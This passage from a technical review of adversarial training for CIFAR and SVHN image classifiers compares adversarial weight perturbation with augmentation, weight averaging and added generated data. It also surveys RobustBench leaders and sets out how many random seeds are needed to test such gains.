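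| CIFAR-10, L2 | 1 million DDPM | WRN-70-16 | +3.81 | +2.16 | +2.07 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 1 million DDPM | WRN-28-10 | +2.48 | +1.75 | +1.62 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 1 million DDPM | WRN-70-16 | +3.31 | +2.62 | +1.35 |
| SVHN, L-infinity | 1 million DDPM | WRN-28-10 | +4.07 | +0.49 | +0.19 |

These scores come from a mixture of AutoAttack's two Auto-PGD attacks and the MultiTargeted attack. On ten CIFAR-10 models, the mixture's robust accuracies were within 0.11 points of AutoAttack's. On CIFAR-100 they were 0.4 to 0.8 points higher than AutoAttack's, so the CIFAR-100 rows are less exact.

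The CutMix gain shrank in all nine settings, and it shrank most where the added data had helped most. In the five settings where the added data alone gave more than 4.8 points, the CutMix gain fell by at least 2.2 points. In the other four it fell by 1.3 points or less. The WRN-70-16 under the L2 limit kept nearly all of its CutMix gain, but its baseline may be an earlier team's model, so that row is less certain.

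Capacity alone doesn't explain why CutMix can help less with added data. CIFAR-100 should strain a small network more than CIFAR-10 does, yet the WRN-28-10 kept almost all of its CutMix gain on CIFAR-100. Without added data, the gain also depends only loosely on network size. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* reports gains of 1.76 points for a ResNet-18, 3.56 for a WRN-34-20 and 2.90 for the larger WRN-70-16. The 800-epoch runs with CutMix may also have stopped before the network reached its capacity, since a WRN-28-10 trained by Wang and colleagues with 20 million generated images kept improving for well over 1,000 epochs. A simpler explanation fits the table about as well. CutMix and added data both supply variety, so CutMix helps less when the data is already varied.

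The gains and losses with external images are also not much larger than the noise. Over ten runs without added data, the spread was 0.39 points for the standard augmentation and 0.24 for CutMix, so the difference between two single runs would have a spread of about 0.46. The loss of 0.99 points is about twice that, and the gain of 0.68 is about one and a half times. Each figure comes from the better of two runs. The fall from a gain of three points to a gain near zero is much larger than the noise, but whether the remaining effect is a gain or a loss is uncertain.

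Applying these results to AWP is an inference. AWP and CutMix both make the training problem harder, so both need a network that can still fit it. AWP's gain also fell by 2.57 points when RST added external images, which themselves gave a gain of 6.45 points. That drop is about what one would expect from the CutMix rows, but it is a single case with uncertain baselines, and AWP does not add variety to the images. If the capacity account is right and applies to AWP, a WRN-28-10 with plenty of added data should gain nothing from AWP or lose a little, while a WRN-70-16 might still gain about half a point.

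### Augmentation and label smoothing with a million EDM images

Wang and colleagues repeated the augmentation test with the newer EDM generator. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with 1 million generated images and replaced the standard augmentation with five others.

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Padding, cropping and flipping | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| Cutout | 91.25% | 63.30% |
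| IDBH | 91.08% | 63.24% |
| RandAugment | 91.14% | 63.12% |
| AutoAugment | 91.23% | 62.86% |
| CutMix | 91.08% | 62.81% |

AutoAugment and RandAugment combine several color and shape changes. IDBH, a recent scheme designed for adversarial training, is the best of the six without added data, but here it finished 0.11 points behind simple cropping. That gap is within the 0.12-point standard deviation that Wang and colleagues measured over five runs. The losses of about half a point with AutoAugment and CutMix are probably real.

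With DDPM images, CutMix had left the robust accuracy of the WRN-28-10 unchanged, so the two teams' results differ slightly. Wang and colleagues suspect that the result depends on implementation, but the runs also differ in generator and length. In both cases, the WRN-28-10 lost all of the three points that CutMix adds on the original data. Wang and colleagues didn't repeat this test on the WRN-70-16, where CutMix had still given a small gain.

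Label smoothing, which spreads a small share of the label's probability evenly over all the classes, did better. With a share of 0.1 and ten classes, the true class gets 0.91 and every other class 0.01. In the runs with 1 million EDM images, this raised robust accuracy from 62.83% to 63.35% and clean accuracy from 90.40% to 91.12%. The gain shrank with larger shares, and at 0.4 robust accuracy was 62.87%.

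Label smoothing added 0.52 points, the same as AWP added to RST, and it needs no extra gradient calculations. A regularizer can therefore still help after a million generated images have stopped robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues report no matching sweep without generated images, so it is unclear whether the generated images reduced the gain. They also didn't test label smoothing together with AWP. The closest evidence comes from the ADR experiments on original data, where softened labels reduced AWP's average gain over WA only from 0.58 to 0.44 points.

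Wang and colleagues also varied beta, the weight on the TRADES penalty. With 1 million EDM images, raising beta from 2 to 5 added 1.03 points of robust accuracy. Raising it to 8 added no more and lowered clean accuracy by another 0.87 points. Training with many generated images may therefore be close to the point where stronger regularization stops helping, at least in a 400-epoch run on this network.

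### Weight averaging still helps with added data

Unlike CutMix, weight averaging (WA) still helps a WRN-28-10 after 500,000 external images have eliminated robust overfitting. Rebuffi and colleagues show this only as a curve under a 40-step PGD attack, so the size of the gain under AutoAttack is unknown.

Their explanation is that WA works as an ensemble, meaning a group of models whose scores are averaged. Suppose that training passes through the weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$ and that the network's scores are close to linear in the weights over the region these span. Then

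$$f_{\bar w}(x)\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}f_{w_i}(x),\qquad \bar w=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i$$

so a single network with averaged weights gives about the same scores as $k$ networks whose scores are averaged. If three snapshots give the true class a lead of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3 over the same rival class, the third is wrong, but the average lead is 0.2 and the ensemble is right. This helps when the snapshots are about equally good and make different mistakes. In one CutMix run, Rebuffi and colleagues compared three snapshots with roughly the same robust accuracy. On average, each made 888 errors on the 10,000 test images that neither of the others made.

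Robust overfitting weakens the ensemble that weight averaging (WA) forms, because the later snapshots are worse. With the standard augmentation, where the network overfits, the best WA decay rate was 0.9925, which averages over roughly the last 130 steps. With CutMix, which prevents overfitting, it was 0.999, or about 1,000 steps. The usual setting without added data was 0.999, so if the baseline used that rather than 0.9925, the three-point gain from CutMix is slightly overstated.

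On the original data, WA added 0.78 points with the standard augmentation and 2.05 with Cutout, both of which overfit. It added more with CutMix (3.14 points) and MixUp (up to 5.79), which don't overfit. The exception was training with no augmentation, where overfitting is presumably at its worst but WA made its largest gain, raising robust accuracy from 42.27% to 49.74%. So WA probably both cancels the errors of individual snapshots and reduces overfitting when it is severe. Only the first effect remains useful with plenty of added data.

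### Weight averaging on top of AWP

Adding WA to AWP gives almost no gain in the published results on original data. A gain would be expected if WA helps when robust accuracy holds steady, because AWP removes most of the late decline. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* compares TRADES-AWP with and without WA in five settings, training for 110 epochs in each.

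| Dataset | Network | TRADES-AWP | TRADES-AWP with WA | WA gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 49.87% | 49.67% | −0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | 55.69% | 55.87% | +0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 25.30% | 25.52% | +0.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10 | 29.54% | 29.59% | +0.05 |
| ImageNette | ResNet-18 | 57.40% | 56.89% | −0.51 |

ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Adding WA to models with AWP gave an average gain of −0.05 points over the five comparisons. In the ADR experiments, adding AWP to models with WA gave a gain of about half a point. WA and AWP therefore seem to provide mostly the same gain on the original data, with AWP providing slightly more.

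One possible reason is that AWP steers the network to a region where nearby weights give nearly the same predictions. Successive snapshots would then make the same mistakes, so averaging them would cancel no errors. This is a guess, but it is easy to check by counting the errors that snapshots of an AWP run don't share, as Rebuffi and colleagues did for CutMix.

### Do other remedies for overfitting add up with weight perturbation?

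Two papers stack other remedies for robust overfitting on weight perturbation and report enough scores to check whether the gains add up.

*Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) introduces weighted optimization trajectories (WOT), which revises the path that training has just taken. The method stores the change in the weights over every 400 steps. After four such changes $\Delta w^1,\dots,\Delta w^4$, it goes back to the weights $w$ where they began and decides how much of each to keep:

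$$\tilde w=w+\sum_{i=1}^{4}\alpha^i\,\Delta w^i,\qquad 0\le\alpha^i\le 1$$

It chooses the coefficients $\alpha^i$ to minimize the adversarial loss on 1,000 images held out from the training set. Coefficients of 1 reproduce ordinary training, while smaller ones undo part of a change that didn't help on unseen images. The revisions start after epoch 100, around when robust overfitting sets in. The WOT-W version uses a single coefficient for the whole network, and WOT-B uses one for each block of layers.

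Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, studied temporal ensembling, which discourages overconfident predictions. For each training image it keeps a running average $z$ of the predicted probabilities $p$ across epochs, $z\leftarrow\eta z+(1-\eta)p$, and adds a penalty when the prediction on the altered image $x'$ moves away from it:

$$\ell\big(f_w(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|p(x')-\hat z(x)\big\|_2^2$$

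Here $\hat z$ is $z$ rescaled to sum to 1, and $\lambda$ is the penalty coefficient. Unlike plain AWP, their weight perturbation moves the weights to raise the loss only on images whose adversarial loss is below a threshold, so it targets the images that the network already fits well.

Both papers use 18-layer ResNets and the original data. The table gives gains in robust accuracy over plain adversarial training. The gains for temporal ensembling are from the best checkpoint, and those for the other methods are over a baseline with early stopping. SWA (stochastic weight averaging) is a form of WA.

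| Partner | Dataset | Partner alone | Weight perturbation alone | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWA | CIFAR-10 | +1.18 | +2.22 | +3.40 | +1.96 |
| WOT-W | CIFAR-10 | +0.93 | +2.22 | +3.15 | +2.41 |
| WOT-B | CIFAR-10 | +1.53 | +2.22 | +3.75 | +2.57 |
| Temporal ensembling | CIFAR-10 | +1.95 | +2.39 | +4.34 | +2.63 |
| Temporal ensembling | CIFAR-100 | +1.14 | +2.09 | +3.23 | +2.03 |
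| Temporal ensembling | SVHN | +0.22 | +6.01 | +6.23 | +5.98 |

The combined gain doesn't equal the sum of the separate gains in any of the six rows. The other regularizers add 1.16 points on average by themselves, but only 0.07 on top of weight perturbation. The largest gain on top of weight perturbation is 0.35 points, from WOT-B. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* reports a standard deviation of up to 0.3 for its three-run averages.

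Weight perturbation still adds 0.7 to 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and 5.8 on SVHN, to models that already use one of the other regularizers. On these small networks, it seems to provide nearly all the benefit of the other regularizers and some that they don't.

Hameed and Buesser looked for the reason in how the networks fit their training images. After the first cut in the learning rate, plain adversarial training pushed the average probability of the true class above 0.5, and over 40% of the training images had a very small loss. With weight perturbation, the average probability was about 0.4 at the end of training, and about 20% of images had a very small loss. Temporal ensembling fell between the two, and combining it with weight perturbation gave results much like those of weight perturbation alone. Weight perturbation already prevented the overconfidence that temporal ensembling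 is meant to prevent. On SVHN, temporal ensembling failed even by itself, because the network fits the training images before the penalty switches on.

As in the RST comparison, the gain from weight perturbation depends on the attack. At the best checkpoint on CIFAR-10, it added 5.52 points against 20-step PGD and 2.39 against AutoAttack.

### Regularizers that add clean accuracy

Hameed and Buesser then added a second component that complements weight perturbation by improving clean accuracy. As the attack alters a training image, they save the first version that the classifier gets wrong. This "boundary example" lies close to the decision boundary and requires only one extra forward pass. Training on it as well as on the fully altered image raised the clean accuracy of the combined method from 81.06% to 83.71% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.60% to 62.50% on CIFAR-100, while robust accuracy fell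 by 0.29 and 0.51 points, respectively. On SVHN, clean accuracy rose by 0.90 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.30.

DAJAT, the method built on TRADES-AWP that trains on simple and strongly altered copies of every image, improves both. It computes a TRADES loss for each copy and adds a Jensen–Shannon term, which penalizes differences between the network's predictions on the copies. It starts with only two attack steps and gradually raises the limit on the image perturbation during training. With two strongly altered copies per image, an epoch on a ResNet-18 took 219 seconds, compared with 228 for TRADES-AWP.

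At 110 epochs on CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 reached 51.48% robust accuracy with DAJAT and 49.67% with TRADES-AWP and WA. Much of that advantage comes from DAJAT needing fewer epochs, since the TRADES-AWP model reached 51.45% when trained for 200. Its clean accuracy was still lower, at 81.99% against 85.99% for DAJAT. When DAJAT also ran for 200 epochs, with more attack steps, it reached 52.50%, which is 1.05 points above TRADES-AWP.

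The gains are larger where there are fewer images per class. On CIFAR-100 at 200 epochs, DAJAT was 1.72 points ahead on ResNet-18 and 3.17 points ahead on WRN-34-10. The WRN-34-10 lead is inflated because its TRADES-AWP baseline fell from 29.59% at 110 epochs to 28.68% at 200. At 110 epochs, the lead was 1.71 points. On ImageNette, the lead was 5.42 points.

It isn't clear how much of DAJAT's robustness comes from the variety of its images. In one set of ResNet-18 results, using a second copy of each image with only simple changes gave 51.30% accuracy under GAMA, a strong attack, about the same as using a copy with AutoAugment (51.23%). In another set, the simple copy gave 49.88% and the AutoAugment copy gave 51.27%. Clean accuracy was higher with AutoAugment in both sets.

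Strong augmentation didn't help AWP without DAJAT's other components. In a two-step version of TRADES-AWP, replacing the simple augmentation with AutoAugment lowered robust accuracy by 1.89 points on ResNet-18 and 1.59 on WRN-34-10. CutMix lowered it by 8.43 points on ResNet-18, or by 2.35 with a better implementation and a smoother activation function. DAJAT also needs its separate batch normalization for simply and strongly augmented images. With three AutoAugment copies and a single set of normalization layers, its robust accuracy fell from 51.81% to 43.57%.

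Both sides of the main DAJAT comparison use AWP, so the comparison shows what the augmentations add to AWP but not how much worse DAJAT would perform without it.

### Which regularizers compete with AWP

Eleven of these comparisons add a regularizer to a model that already has weight perturbation. Six add weight averaging, three add temporal ensembling and two add WOT. The average change in robust accuracy is 0.02 points. This result is best supported for weight averaging, because those comparisons come from two teams and the ADR experiments agree with them. The evidence against temporal ensembling and WOT comes from one paper each. All eleven comparisons use only original data, and nine use an 18-layer ResNet, so a large network could behave differently.

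DAJAT's mix of augmentations still seems to help when combined with AWP, based on one paper that tested two architectures and three datasets. The one-vs-the-rest loss of Kanai and colleagues also still helped when combined with AWP. Boundary examples improve clean accuracy but not robust accuracy. Label smoothing is untested here.

A regularizer whose benefit overlaps with AWP's can still help when training data is added. WA, for example, adds nothing to AWP but still helps with 500,000 external images. Augmentation can add to AWP when applied carefully, but on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it loses most or all of its gain once the network trains on a million generated images. DAJAT would probably lose some of its gain too, since it helps most where images are scarce, and its reported gains are also larger on smaller subsets of CIFAR-10.

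This counts against the idea that AWP and added data are interchangeable. If they had the same effects, WA should help equally on top of either. AWP seems to do part of what added data does, by preventing the late decline, and part of what WA does, by making the result less dependent on the exact final weights. A data-rich run without WA might therefore still gain from AWP, while one with WA already has both effects. The weak point in this argument is that the evidence that WA still helps with added data comes from one PGD curve for one network.

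## What the leading RobustBench entries use

The strongest classifiers on RobustBench use one family of recipes, which combines the TRADES loss, weight averaging (WA) and millions of generated images. The listed settings for these recipes do not include AWP. The clearest example of combining AWP with added data is Wu and colleagues' RST model (RST-AWP), which ranks 33rd on CIFAR-10.

### The standings in April 2026

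In April 2026, the newest of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench dated from 2024, so the table reflects the field as it stood about two years earlier. It ranks models by best known robust accuracy, which is the accuracy under AutoAttack unless another attack gives a lower figure.

The models ranked first and third come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The top model is a WRN-94-16 with 73.71% robust accuracy. In *Robust Principles* (2023), Peng, Xu and colleagues trained the fourth-ranked model, a modified WRN-70-16, with the recipe of Wang and colleagues, whose own WRN-70-16 ranks fifth.

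All 32 models above RST-AWP used added data. The highest-ranked model without any is 38th, at 58.09%.

The next table gives the settings of nine CIFAR-10 entries that use added data. All nine use the TRADES loss. "No" in the AWP column means that the team does not list AWP among the run's settings.

| Rank | Entry | Network | Added data | WA | AWP | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
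| 1 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | Yes | No | 73.71% |
| 3 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-82-8 | 300 million generated | Yes | No | 71.59% |
| 4 | Peng and colleagues | Modified WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | Yes | No | 71.07% |
| 5 | Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | Yes | No | 70.69% |
| 10 | Wang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 20 million generated | Yes | No | 67.31% |
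| 11 | Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 500,000 external | Yes | No | 66.56% |
| 17 | Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 1 million generated | Yes | No | 64.20% |
| 29 | Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 1 million generated | Yes | No | 60.73% |
| 33 | Wu and colleagues (RST-AWP) | WRN-28-10 | 500,000 external | No | Yes | 60.04% |

Two other well-known recipes that use generated images also rank above RST-AWP. A WRN-70-16 from Gowal and colleagues is 12th, with 66.10% robust accuracy after training with 100 million generated images. The WRN-70-16 from *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, by Pang and colleagues (2022), is 20th, with 63.35% after training with 1 million.

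On CIFAR-100, RobustBench ranks the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues first, with 42.67% accuracy under AutoAttack, and their WRN-28-10 fifth, with 38.83%. Both models were trained on 50 million generated images.

### How the recipe spread

Wang and colleagues adapted their recipe from Rebuffi and colleagues. It uses TRADES with a beta of 5, weight averaging with a decay of 0.995, and label smoothing of 0.1. The WRN-70-16 models train for 2,000 epochs at a batch size of 1,024 and reach a clean accuracy of 93.25% on CIFAR-10 and 75.22% on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues list the AWP models of Wu and colleagues among their baselines, but neither their main settings nor their appendix includes AWP.

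Peng and colleagues kept this recipe and changed the network. They made it narrower and deeper, reduced the image resolution more gradually in the first layers, and added squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which let the network rescale each channel according to the whole image. They also replaced ReLU with SiLU. With these changes, the WRN-70-16 gained 1.94 points under plain adversarial training on the original data, 1.31 with 1 million generated images and 0.38 with 50 million. The gain shrank as generated images were added, similar to what happened with CutMix, although the loss also changes between the first two settings.

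Bartoldson and colleagues kept the recipe too and asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more images. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images each, and fitted a formula to the resulting test loss under attack:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $A$, $B$, $E$, $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. Training takes about $7822\,N D$ floating-point operations, so a given compute budget fixes the product $ND$, and the formula gives the best split between network size and data.

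According to these fits, the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues was too large for its computation budget. It has 267 million parameters and trained on 100 million images, counting repeats. With the same computation, a WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters, can train on about 340 million images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it and reached 71.59% robust accuracy, 0.90 points more than Wang and colleagues. They also matched the earlier robustness with 20% less training computation. AWP increases the computation for TRADES by about 17%, so for a run like the 2023 one, choosing a better balance of model size and training images saves roughly as much computation as AWP would add.

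The top-ranked model was scaled up further. It is a WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million images, with one original image for every seven generated ones.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports newer results that are not in the RobustBench tables. It replaces the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small patches and learns how they relate to each other. The largest model, ViT-L/2, reached 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 result is 1.26 points above that of Bartoldson and colleagues. The paper gives the gain over the previous best as 3.9 points because it compares against the model of Peng and colleagues.

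This model also uses TRADES, WA, label smoothing and the EDM images that Wang and colleagues generated, and its listed settings don't include AWP. The main changes are a different optimizer (Lion), a beta of 3 on CIFAR-10, and much longer training. ViT-L/2 reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000. The smaller ViT-B/2 gained 1.21 points with 6,000 epochs instead of 2,000. Wu, Song and colleagues tested the last checkpoint of each run without early stopping, so long training doesn't seem to have caused serious robust overfitting, even though this type of network overfits easily on small datasets.

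Label smoothing of 0.1 raised the robust accuracy of ViT-B/2 from 70.52% to 71.07%, nearly the same gain Wang and colleagues measured on a WRN-28-10 with 1 million images. Some regularization therefore still helps with 50 million generated images.

### Entries that modify a trained model

Several high-ranking entries are modified or combined versions of existing models, so their training recipes, including any use of AWP, come from the original models. Counting them as further evidence about AWP would count the same training runs twice.

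MeanSparse (2024) adds an operator to a trained network that removes small variations in its internal features. There are MeanSparse versions of the models by Bartoldson, Peng and Wang. A 2021 entry adds a neural ODE block (layers that solve a differential equation) to a WRN-70-16 by Rebuffi and colleagues. The scores below are from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards.

| Modified entry | Original model | Original, best known | Modified, AutoAttack | Modified, best known |
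|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson, WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | Peng, modified WRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | Wang, WRN-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | Rebuffi, WRN-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the modification raised the AutoAttack score, but a stronger attack brought robust accuracy below that of the original model. For MeanSparse, the stronger attack was Auto-PGD with a smooth approximation replacing the added operator in gradient calculations. For the neural ODE, the stronger attack included adversarial images made against the original model. RobustBench invites such attacks because new defenses may adapt to AutoAttack, and its maintainers treat these attacks as complementary to the standard score.

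The same caution applies to AWP claims. AWP changes how a network is trained, not its structure, so this kind of failure is less likely. But a one-point gain under a fixed attack is smaller than several of the errors in this table.

Two more entries combine models. MixedNUTS (2024) mixes the outputs of a robust WRN-70-16 and a more accurate ResNet-152 without further training, and ranks sixth on CIFAR-10 with 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. Adaptive smoothing, in eighth place, uses the same two types of network and adds a third that controls the mixing. The robust networks in both entries were trained on 50 million generated images.

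The MeanSparse entries can confuse anyone who filters the table by extra data, because RobustBench marks them as using it but marks the original models as not using it.

### Where AWP does appear

In late 2020, when RobustBench listed 45 robust models, RST-AWP ranked fourth on CIFAR-10. The three models above it also used external data. Since then, 29 more models have passed it.

AWP probably didn't cause the fall. Rebuffi and colleagues trained the same type of network, a WRN-28-10, on 500,000 external images and reached 63.05% without AWP, three points more than RST-AWP. Their recipe had weight averaging and other improvements that the 2020 recipe lacked. Adding AWP to RST gained about half a point, so the rest of the recipe mattered far more than AWP did. The comparison doesn't show how much AWP would add to the better recipe.

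Two CIFAR-100 entries have AWP in their title or notes, and neither uses added data. The WRN-34-10 of Wu and colleagues is 30th with 28.86%. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (2021), which uses a normally trained classifier to guide the robust one, has a WRN-34-10 with AWP in 19th place with 31.20%. The same method and network scored 29.33% without AWP, so AWP may have added close to two points, but the model without AWP was trained with a slightly smaller perturbation limit.

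The 31.20% is also slightly above the 31.15% that *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2022) reports for a WRN-34-10 trained on 1 million generated images. At the time, a good loss with AWP could apparently match a million generated images on CIFAR-100. It no longer matches generated data, since the smaller WRN-28-10 of Wang and colleagues, trained with 50 million images from a better generator, is more than seven points ahead.

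Searching RobustBench's notes for "AWP" misses some models that use it. DAJAT builds on TRADES-AWP, and its WRN-34-10 has a robust accuracy of 57.81% on CIFAR-10 and 31.85% on CIFAR-100, but neither RobustBench entry lists AWP. The notes mainly cover generated images, perturbation limits and unusual evaluations. A paper's list of settings and its training code are the places to check whether a model used AWP.

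*Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) trained a WRN-28-10 on 20 million generated images and reached 67.73% robust accuracy, 0.42 points above the model of Wang and colleagues, which used the same network and number of images. The new loss may not account for the whole gain, because the RobustBench note gives only the number of images and doesn't show whether the two runs used the same regularizers, including AWP.

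### Why the missing AWP is weak evidence

One model reaches 73.71% without AWP, so AWP isn't necessary for that score. The leaderboard has no pair of data-rich runs that shows whether adding AWP to the same run would have raised or lowered the score.

Wang and colleagues started from the pipeline of Rebuffi and colleagues, and the other three teams then followed Wang and colleagues. The choice to leave out AWP may have been made once, in early 2021, only months after Wu and colleagues published the method, and copied afterward. AWP's absence may therefore not reflect separate judgments by several expert teams.

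No team reports trying AWP in one of these recipes and dropping it. Wang and colleagues varied the batch size, label smoothing, beta, augmentation, share of original images and quality of the generator, but report no run with AWP. Peng and colleagues and Bartoldson and colleagues also report no such run in the main text of their papers. Wang and colleagues did test CutMix. They had left it out, following Pang and colleagues, and then published a test in which it lowered robust accuracy.

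Training time is a plausible reason for not trying AWP. Wang and colleagues needed 9.93 minutes per epoch to train the WRN-70-16 on eight A100 GPUs, so the 2,000-epoch run took about 14 days. If AWP lengthens training in proportion to its extra computation, it would have added more than two days. A team with a fixed budget could use that time for more epochs or a larger network, which were known to help.

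Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 still has room to improve. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack to three members of their team and GPT-4, who judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had changed them so much that their original labels no longer clearly applied. The model's robust accuracy on the other 9,273 test images is 79.49%. Even if so small a group misjudged some images, errors on valid images make up about 19% of the full test set, far more than adversarial weight perturbation has ever removed on CIFAR-10.

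AWP may also help if the network memorizes the original images. If the 500 million images in Bartoldson and colleagues' largest run include the originals, the network saw each original about 1,250 times. In Wang and colleagues' longest run, the network saw each original about 480 times, and robust accuracy didn't decline. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a model on generated images alone, and it reached 71.7%, so repeated originals aren't necessary for a high score.

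AWP may help more when the generated images are poor. Bartoldson and colleagues found that networks overfit sooner on lower-quality images, even though nearly all their runs used each image only once. The leading entries all use good generators, so their results are little guide for a team that has to use a weaker one.

Comparing a new AWP run with a published score won't show whether AWP helps, because different teams get different results from the same recipe. Peng and colleagues trained an ordinary WRN-28-10 with the recipe of Wang and colleagues, using 1 million generated images, a batch size of 512 and 400 epochs. They got 61.66%, while Wang and colleagues reported 63.35%. For the WRN-70-16, the figures were 65.02% and 65.54%. The activation function may explain part of this, since Peng and colleagues use ReLU by default and Wang and colleagues use SiLU. These gaps of 1.7 and 0.5 points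 are as large as any gain AWP is likely to give in such a run.

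## How to test whether weight perturbation still helps in a given setup

Because scores vary so much between teams, a useful test compares runs that share the same code and generated images and differ only in whether they use AWP.

### Four arms

In the full test, the researcher runs four training setups, each with several random seeds. Each seed fixes the initial weights, the order of the images and the random crops.

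| | Original data only | With added data |
|---|---|---|
| Without AWP | $R_{00}$ | $R_{01}$ |
| With AWP | $R_{10}$ | $R_{11}$ |

These are the four scores of the overlap calculation for the 2020 runs, except that each $R$ is now a mean over seeds. The AWP gains and the difference between them are

$$G_{\text{orig}}=R_{10}-R_{00},\qquad G_{\text{data}}=R_{11}-R_{01},\qquad D=G_{\text{data}}-G_{\text{orig}}$$

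If $D$ is zero, AWP helps as much with added data as without it. If $D$ equals $-G_{\text{orig}}$, AWP gives no gain with added data, and if $D$ is lower than that, AWP hurts. Deciding whether to use AWP in a data-rich run requires only $G_{\text{data}}$, and so only the two arms with added data. All four arms are needed to show that AWP and added data complement or replace each other.

$D$ can be slightly negative even without overlap, because a better model has fewer errors left to fix. Suppose AWP raises robust accuracy from 54.4% to 57.4% on the original data, which removes 6.6% of the errors. If it removed the same share from a model at 63.35%, it would add only 2.4 points, so $D$ would be −0.6.

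Settings have to match within a column of the table but can differ across columns. Rebuffi and colleagues train for 400 epochs with a weight-averaging decay of 0.999 on the original data, and for 800 epochs with a decay of 0.995 when they add images. Using one recipe for both columns would put one of them at a disadvantage. If the recipes differ, $D$ compares AWP's gain under two good recipes, which should be noted in the write-up.

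### How much results vary between runs

Most published comparisons in this field use one run per setup. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, describes this as common practice in computer vision and objects that nobody checks whether the results are statistically valid. Repeating runs takes especially large amounts of compute in adversarial training, but two teams repeated some of their CIFAR-10 runs with a WRN-28-10. Wang and colleagues' five runs with 1 million generated images averaged 63.35%, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. Rebuffi and colleagues' ten runs with the usual augmentation and no added data had a standard deviation of 0.39 points.

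If a single run has standard deviation $\sigma$ and each arm has $n$ seeds, the standard error of an AWP gain (the typical distance between the measured gain and the true one) is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. With three seeds per arm,

$$\mathrm{SE}(G_{\text{data}})=0.12\sqrt{2/3}\approx0.10,\qquad \mathrm{SE}(G_{\text{orig}})=0.39\sqrt{2/3}\approx0.32$$

$$\mathrm{SE}(D)=\sqrt{0.10^2+0.32^2}\approx0.33$$

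Nearly all the noise in $D$ comes from the arms without added data, so extra seeds for measuring $D$ should go there. Three seeds are plenty to detect an overlap as large as the 2.57 points in the 2020 RST comparison, which is almost eight standard errors. An overlap of half a point would be only one and a half standard errors.

To plan the number of seeds, *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends a standard power calculation. For a two-sided test at the 5% level that should detect a true effect $\Delta$ four times out of five, each arm needs

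$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

In the reinforcement-learning experiments behind that recommendation, showing a 2-point gain would take about a hundred seeds per arm. Results for robust image classifiers vary far less between seeds. The table applies the formula to AWP, and its second column assumes more variation, in case runs with added data vary more than the five-run figure suggests.

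| True effect | $G_{\text{data}}$, if $\sigma=0.12$ | $G_{\text{data}}$, if $\sigma=0.30$ | $G_{\text{orig}}$, $\sigma=0.39$ | $D$, $\sigma=0.12$ and $0.39$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 3 | 16 | 27 | 30 |
| 0.5 points | 1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Entries of 1 or 2 are too low in practice, because the formula treats $\sigma$ as known and a team needs at least three seeds per arm to estimate its own $\sigma$ even roughly. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, also warn that error rates can be off when the data violate the test's assumptions.

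This formula should use only the variation between independent runs. Variation between checkpoints of a single run is easier to measure, but it doesn't measure how much a second run's result would differ from the first.

### Judging a half-point gain from one run

Suppose a paper trains one model with AWP and one without, both on a million generated images, and reports a gain of 0.5 points. The standard error of the difference between two single runs is $0.12\sqrt2\approx0.17$, so the gain is 2.9 standard errors. Because the standard deviation of 0.12 is estimated from only five runs, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. On the original data, the same gain would be less than one standard error (0.55) and would be very weak evidence.

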